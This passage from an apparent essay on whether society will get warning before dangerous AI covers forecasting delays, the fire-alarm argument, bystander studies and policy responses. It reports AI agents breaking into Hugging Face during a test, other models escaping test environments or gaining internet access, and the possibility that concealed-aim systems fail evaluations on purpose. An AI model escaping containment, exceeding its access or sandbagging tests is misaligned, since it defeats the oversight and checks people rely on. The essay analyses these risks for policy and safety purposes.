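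The factor matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review became public on November 5, nearly four months after that date.

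Take four months as the delay, then, and use Epoch's index for the gap. These gaps are invented, since nobody knows the real one.

| Gap | Warning at 14 points a year | Warning at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 20 months | 8 months |
| 14 points | 8 months | 2 months |
| 7 points | 2 months | None (the danger level was passed a month earlier) |

Doubling the rate more than halves the warning, because AI covers the gap in half the time but the delay stays the same. When the gap is small enough, outsiders get no warning. If the rate starts at 14 points a year and doubles smoothly every year, AI covers a gap of 28 points in about 15 months, which leaves 11 months of warning after the delay. People who assumed a constant rate would have expected 20 months, and would have noticed their mistake only gradually.

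The gap is the weakest part of the estimate. If it is anywhere from 14 to 70 points, the warning at the slower rate could be anywhere from 8 months to nearly 5 years, and measuring the rate better would not narrow that range much. The danger level may not even correspond to a score on a general index. A model might be excellent at every part of AI research except choosing what to work on, as the tests of research judgment suggest some are. The index could then rise for years with limited effect on the pace of research, just as planes got faster for 16 years without taking business from ocean liners. If somebody then supplied the missing skill, all the other gains would take effect together.

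The delay is easier to shorten, but companies have reasons to keep it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a convenient excuse, but it is also a real difficulty, because the details that would show the public how close a company is to automating its research might also show its rivals how to automate theirs.

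Unreleased models are the other source of delay. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one step up with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added scores for internal models, so an outsider with excellent judgment could have missed it by relying on the public record.

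### Experts who misjudged how near they were

People who build a technology can misjudge how soon it will work, even though they have better information than outsiders. In 1908 Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In 1939 Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility, and in 1942 he led the team that produced one. Yudkowsky uses both cases to argue that there will be no unmistakable warning before superintelligence arrives.

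A respected theory can mislead a whole field. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when extremely cold. Physicists thought a theory from 1957 ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and in 1987 a related material did so at more than 90 degrees. The first discovery gave only about a year's notice of the second.

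Some recent gains in AI also came sooner than experts expected. Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050, and it came in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt and METR's team follow AI for a living and think it is dangerous, so they had no obvious motive to guess low.

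Experts, including AI's founders, have also predicted advances too early. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a ten-person summer study at Dartmouth College, which they thought could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

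The stories about Wright and Fermi are also a biased sample, because people retell a pessimistic guess only if it came just before a triumph. Samuel Langley, a well-funded rival of the Wrights, also expected to fly in 1903, but his machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before their success. Nobody has collected the guesses of all the inventors who correctly thought they were decades away.

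These cases show that experts can misjudge by decades, in either direction, how close they are to succeeding. The Wrights' case alone would suggest that superintelligence could arrive at any moment, and Simon's alone that it is always further off than people think. Together they are a reason to put more weight on measurements and to be suspicious of anyone who is very sure of a date, including the people building the technology.

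Fermi's case is useful for AI because it illustrates that an expert's guess is least reliable before anyone has found the right thing to measure. Fermi was unsure whether a chain reaction was possible because nobody had yet measured how many spare neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus gives off. Physicists measured this within months and found that a chain reaction probably was possible. In 1942, Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in layers, and by checking the neutron count as it grew, they could predict fairly well which layer would start the reaction.

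### What to measure

New data will settle some of the present disputes. If OpenAI's loss was falling quickly because of a backlog, it should go back to falling slowly once the backlog is gone. Over six months, the old rate would lower it by about 0.01 and the new rate by about 0.08, a difference that should be easy to see in the next few models. If Anthropic's scores jumped once in 2026, they should continue at the old pace from a higher starting point. If the pace has changed, they will move further from the old trend every month.

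Other measures of ability are nearing the limits of what they can measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It works much like the last column of the table for the 50-step task. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Evaluators need tasks that take people weeks, and they should record how often a model makes mistakes along the way as well as whether it finishes.

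Loss is worth publishing because a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, and Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. He published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki. Outsiders would also need a measure of the later stages of training, because a company could keep its loss steady, put its effort into those stages and appear to be making no progress.

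To shorten the delay, companies could publish three dates for every model: when training ended, when staff began to use it, and when anyone outside the company learned what it could do. These dates would not help a competitor much. A company could also measure how much AI speeds up AI research by giving randomly chosen teams the newest model some weeks before the others and comparing their results. Such an experiment would be far better evidence than METR's figure of 80 percent, which is a judgment from interviews and internal data.

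To measure how far a system is from being dangerous, testers need a list of the abilities that would make it dangerous, such as breaking out of a company's computers and staying hidden, or running a research program without human help. Each ability needs its own test, divided into steps. Testers would also have to rule out deliberate failure, since a system with concealed aims might fail on purpose.

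The most decisive measurement would be a record of how far models' scores differed from what their developers expected. Before training a model, a company would give an outside evaluator the scores it expected on each of these tests, and the evaluator would publish them next to the real scores after the model's release. Anthropic already makes forecasts of this kind and showed METR some of them. If the forecasts for long hacking and research tasks were right to within a month or two for several models in a row, insiders, at least, could probably see a dangerous ability coming. If they were often wrong by a year's worth of progress, nobody could rely on a warning time shorter than a year, however smooth the general index looked.

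## Whether people would act on a warning

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for human-level AI. He meant that no event, however striking, would lead people to agree that the danger was close and it was time to respond.

Yudkowsky points out that most fire alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He argues that they hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. When an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody has to be embarrassed about leaving.

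### The smoke-filled room

His evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, or 38 percent. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it.

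If each student in the groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³), far more than actually did. Each student apparently tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw two other people looking calm.

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* describes a similar test that researchers at Brown University later ran with a real fire alarm. Half of the 150 participants were in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it.

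| Situation | Reported smoke (1968) | Left when the alarm rang (Brown) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75% | 26 of 50 |
| With two others who were also unaware | 38% of groups | Not tested |
| With one or more actors who did nothing | 10% | 9 of 50 |
| With an actor who left | Not tested | 38 of 50 |

These results confirm that people tend to stay calm when those around them do, but they are awkward for Yudkowsky's metaphor because an alarm isn't enough to make leaving feel safe. Only about half of the people who were alone left when the alarm rang, and fewer than one in five left when the person beside them ignored it. People are much more likely to leave if somebody else gets up first.

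The wider research on bystanders is more hopeful, because the presence of others discourages people less when the danger is obvious. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found this pattern, although overall people were less likely to help when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation. In an earlier experiment described by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those with a companion. When he was large and frightening, 44 percent of those alone and 40 percent of those with a companion went to help.

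*Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

People in those conflicts could see that something was wrong, while the students in 1968 had to decide whether the smoke signaled danger. The experiment's finding is therefore best supported for ambiguous dangers, and the evidence about superintelligence is ambiguous.

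### Whether the evidence has to stay ambiguous

Yudkowsky expected the evidence that human-level AI was near to stay ambiguous almost until it arrived. When a machine does something impressive, people can conclude either that machines are becoming intelligent or that the task was easier than it looked. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, most researchers reasonably drew the second conclusion. Yudkowsky also noticed that leading scientists said they would believe human-level AI was near once they could see how to build it, or once their own work stopped feeling difficult. Neither is likely to happen until human-level AI is nearly finished.

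At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs were scoring 50 to 60 percent, and the researcher was confident they would not reach 80 to 90 percent in that time. Within months, a program scored about 70 percent.

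One way to picture his view is as someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, that person should expect to need 20 more. If AI progress were like this, nobody could tell when the end was near. The comparison is too pessimistic because researchers can track much of AI's progress, even if the distance to a dangerous system is still uncertain.

Yudkowsky was partly wrong about what people would feel able to say. He thought they would always fear looking foolish if they called human-level AI imminent, except perhaps very near the end. By the summer of 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that automated AI research could be close. Yudkowsky could reply that we are now very near the end, or that people can talk about a danger without acting on it.

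Another objection is that people obey fire alarms because their schools drilled them. If so, a company or government could choose a warning sign in advance and rehearse what to do. AI companies' safety thresholds are an attempt at this. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached its "critical" tier of danger, the company would pause development until it had better controls. In August 2026 it determined that its Astra model might have reached that tier for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused some work and delayed the model, but it also began rewriting the rules. It had a fair reason, since most of the rules dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. But rules set in advance are of limited use if a company can change them once a model seems to have crossed the threshold.

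### Eight conditions for a useful warning

People who expect the public to wake up in time often hope for a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act on a larger danger. In the summer of 2026, researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier development listed eight conditions that such an event would have to meet:

1. It has to be likely to happen.
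2. It has to come early enough for people to prevent something worse.
3. People have to feel its effects strongly.
4. It has to be sudden, so that people don't get used to it by degrees.
5. It has to surprise them, or they will have no reason to change their minds.
6. They have to believe that AI caused it.
7. It has to turn them against further AI development, and not make them want more AI for protection.
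8. Somebody has to have a workable response ready.

The researchers then checked the events people mention most often against the first seven conditions. A pandemic created with AI's help would be sudden and terrible, but it might be impossible to trace. Scientists still dispute where Covid-19 came from, and it would be harder to find out whether an AI model had helped. Doctors would also use AI to fight the disease, which could make the technology more popular. Covid caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths by the researchers' figures, and governments have still done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

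Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but companies tend to respond by buying AI defenses. The public judges these attacks by how much they disrupt daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved. If an AI weapon succeeded, armies would probably want more.

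People might not realize that an AI system was responsible even if it killed thousands. Suppose a system that ran intensive care equipment decided that some patients were better off dead and killed them. Local news might first blame a power cut in one hospital and a faulty update in another. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

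The researchers concluded that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response, so governments should act now. Their eight conditions do make success look unlikely. If each had a 70 percent chance of being met, and they were independent, a single event would have only about a 6 percent chance of meeting them all. But there may be many events, and with ten, the chance that at least one met all eight conditions would be about 45 percent. Not all the conditions are essential, since a weak warning can still persuade some people and help the next one succeed. The researchers' conclusion is a good reason not to wait for a disaster, but it doesn't show that warnings are useless.

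### The case that nobody has to die first

Other people who worry about AI think governments could act without a disaster. In August 2026 one of them argued that most comparisons are with the wrong kind of danger. Politicians could usually wait for an accident before they regulated an industry, because their own lives were not at stake. He said a superintelligence could kill everyone, including them, so once they understand this they should take it as seriously as a possible war. He cited nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details.

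The example shows that leaders can foresee a danger, but it gives less reason to trust that they will respond well. Roosevelt's government responded to Einstein's letter by building the bomb. The two superpowers then built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while saying they wanted none. A leader who believes that AI could be immensely powerful may decide that his country must have it first.

Later events are more encouraging. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war in October 1962, and in August 1963 they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did so without another nuclear attack, although Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the weapons could do, and the public had been worrying about fallout since the Castle Bravo test in 1954. The ban also helped each side trust the other, because scientists could detect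 an atmospheric test from far away. Detecting whether a rival is training a stronger AI model is much harder.

### How the Hugging Face incident measures up

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best test so far of whether people will act on a warning about AI.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Early enough | Unclear | Today's models can't take over, but nobody knows how much time is left |
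| Strongly felt | Mostly not | It shook people in the industry, but nobody was hurt and daily life went on |
| Sudden | Yes | The public learned of OpenAI's role in one announcement |
| Surprising | Yes, to insiders | Even Cotra, who studies these dangers, had expected something milder |
| Blamed on AI | Yes | OpenAI said its own agents were responsible |
| Turned people against AI development | Partly | Many people asked for better brakes, but few wanted to stop |
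| Response ready | Partly | Drafts of a law and a treaty existed, but no means of verifying a slowdown |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. People found that out partly by luck, and might never have known if OpenAI had missed the alert or kept quiet about it.

As a warning, the breach was weakest in how strongly people felt it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but most people had no such experience. A warning shot misses by definition, so anyone who wants to can take it as reassurance. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, many people found the threats funny because it obviously couldn't carry them out.

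Governments that want to act on a warning already have a draft agreement to consider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications. No government has adopted the agreement.

### What people did next

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet.

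The statement worked somewhat like the person who gets up first in the Brown experiment. An employee who might have felt foolish alone could see that senior colleagues and rivals had signed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. He also reproduces a count made shortly after publication, in which the signers were about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

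Mowshowitz thinks the cautious wording was necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the wording hid the danger. By his account, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, officials would close it immediately.

The signers say they haven't slowed down because of competition, which Axios compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company gains 10 if it races while its rival slows down, 6 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and nothing if it slows down alone. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 6. Now suppose the company decides that racing alone would probably end in disaster, and values it at 4 instead of 10. It would then prefer to slow down if its rival did, but would still race if its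 rival raced. Fear of dying could therefore remove the temptation to cheat, but each company would still need proof that the other had slowed down. The signers were asking for a way to provide that proof.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require the largest developers to report incidents and to be able to shut down their models. Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026) reports that it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model. According to The Next Web, such an order could be justified if, for example, a model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, resists being shut down or kills at least ten people. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

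The incident publicized the bill but did not prompt it. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization Review, 2026) notes that the published draft is dated July 13, before the attack became public. The bill was also not clearly a sign of hostility to AI. One supporter, quoted in the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), called it a "braking system that lets American AI accelerate".

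A kill switch would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not know what they were doing. The duty to report incidents might help more, since it would alert other companies. The bill exempts controlled tests of a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI thought it was running such a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption would still apply after the agents got out.

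OpenAI made the most immediate changes. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule for its automatic monitors, which must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the work. Stopping is therefore the default, whereas in the smoke-filled room nothing happened unless somebody spoke up.

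According to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded faster than it had in July, but the second escape showed that the first repairs had not been enough.

State legislators called the behavior of these models a warning shot in a September statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked AI companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development that outsiders could verify, and conceded that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

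Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

### Which of these responses bind anyone

| Response | Legal force |
|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's pauses and monitoring rules | None; OpenAI can change them |
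| State legislators' statement | None |
| European investigations | Could lead to fines or limits on sales, but only planned as of early December |

The European Union had passed its AI Act before July, and since August the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which might put internal tests outside the Commission's authority. On August 6, Lieu was still calling for Congress to pass his bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026).

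The US government had taken stronger action before the incident. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This suggests that governments can act before anyone dies. But the officials worried mainly about people misusing the models, not about a model escaping from its developer's tests.

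### Whether stronger models came out more slowly

OpenAI delayed one model, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7. Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that neither company was stopping.

By October, outside researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra on physics problems. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the best score on Epoch's index above its earlier trend.

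OpenAI's two pauses added up to about 25 days. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the index would rise by about one point in that time, whereas Fable 5.2 beat the old record by five. OpenAI also stopped only part of its work. The pauses may have made OpenAI's training safer, but they were far too short to slow the frontier noticeably.

### Too many alarms

A series of small warnings can also make people pay less attention. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that by August 10 Anthropic and Meta had said their models had escaped test environments, and the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. If nothing terrible follows, staff may come to regard escapes as a normal part of testing. Before major accidents, engineers have mistakenly taken each minor fault that did no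 harm as proof that the system could tolerate such faults.

Automatic monitors have a similar problem. Suppose one training run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous run but also raises a false alarm on one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would see about 100 false alarms for each real one. They would soon expect every alert to be false, and under OpenAI's rule they would have 30 minutes to report that an alert is false.

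Acting on a false alarm can also do harm, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did. But a good policy for rare disasters will nearly always look mistaken. If missing a real warning does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing makes sense whenever the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. At that threshold, about 99 pauses in 100 will prove unnecessary. People who judge the policy by its record will want to end it, and so will companies that lose money from each pause.

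The best protection is to make the first response to an alarm small and easy to reverse. A company can pause one training run for a day to investigate, but banning a whole field for years requires much stronger evidence. Engineers can also learn from small failures, as they do from air crashes, even when the public has stopped listening to warnings.

### What would count for each side

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if it has not passed by then. A lapse alone would be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since most bills fail and the sponsors could try again. The evidence would be stronger if the European investigations also ended without changing how the companies contain their models, or if another break-in as serious as July's led to fewer precautions than the first. The clearest sign would be if a company reached a danger level at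 which it had promised to stop, then changed the promise and carried on.

A response to a warning would support the more hopeful view only if someone had to give up something they wanted. A law that stopped a company from releasing a model it wanted to sell, because people might lose control of it, would count. So would an agreement between the United States and China that let each inspect the other's largest data centers. A slowdown in Epoch's index would count only if the companies had announced it beforehand and still had the chips to go faster, because progress could also slow for technical reasons.
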